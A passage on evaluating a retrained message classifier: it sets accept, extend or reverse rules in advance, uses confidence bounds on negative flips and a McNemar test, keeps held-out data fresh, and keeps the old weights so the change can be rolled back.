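The supplier should set its limits before it retrains, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that builds such a limit into training, by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed constant. The supplier can apply the same idea to its test results:

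| Decision | Results on the retrained copies |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every copy handles the held-out danger reports, clearly beats the superficial baseline, does no worse than before on nearby combinations, and keeps negative flips and their cost within the limits |
| Extend | The danger reports are right, but the new errors are concentrated in one or two combinations |
| Reverse | The danger reports are still wrong after a second batch, or new errors are spread over many combinations and cost more than the repair saves |

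For the danger reports, "handles" could mean no errors on 100 messages, which still leaves a possible error rate of 3%. The limit on negative flips should also apply to the highest rate that remains possible. With 18 flips in 1,000 messages, the true rate could be as high as 2.7%, so a supplier that tolerates 2% can accept at most 12 flips. The supplier does not need a significant gain on ordinary mail, since the repair concerns about ten messages a month. But it should reject the repair if there are more breaks than fixes and the McNemar result is above 3.84. If the supplier uses these tests to pick the best of its copies, it has to test that copy again on fresh messages, because the copy's score is partly luck.

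Extending the training set means writing contrast pairs for the damaged combination, adding them to the existing examples and repeating all the tests. This rule would apply to Qi and Wang's negation result, for which the natural next batch would be negations about absent objects. Any test message that helped reveal the new problem or inspired a new example must be removed from the test set, so each extension needs new held-out messages.

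The supplier can reverse the repair only if it has kept the old weights, threshold and training file. It then restores the old classifier and sends every polite report of danger to a person, whatever its score.
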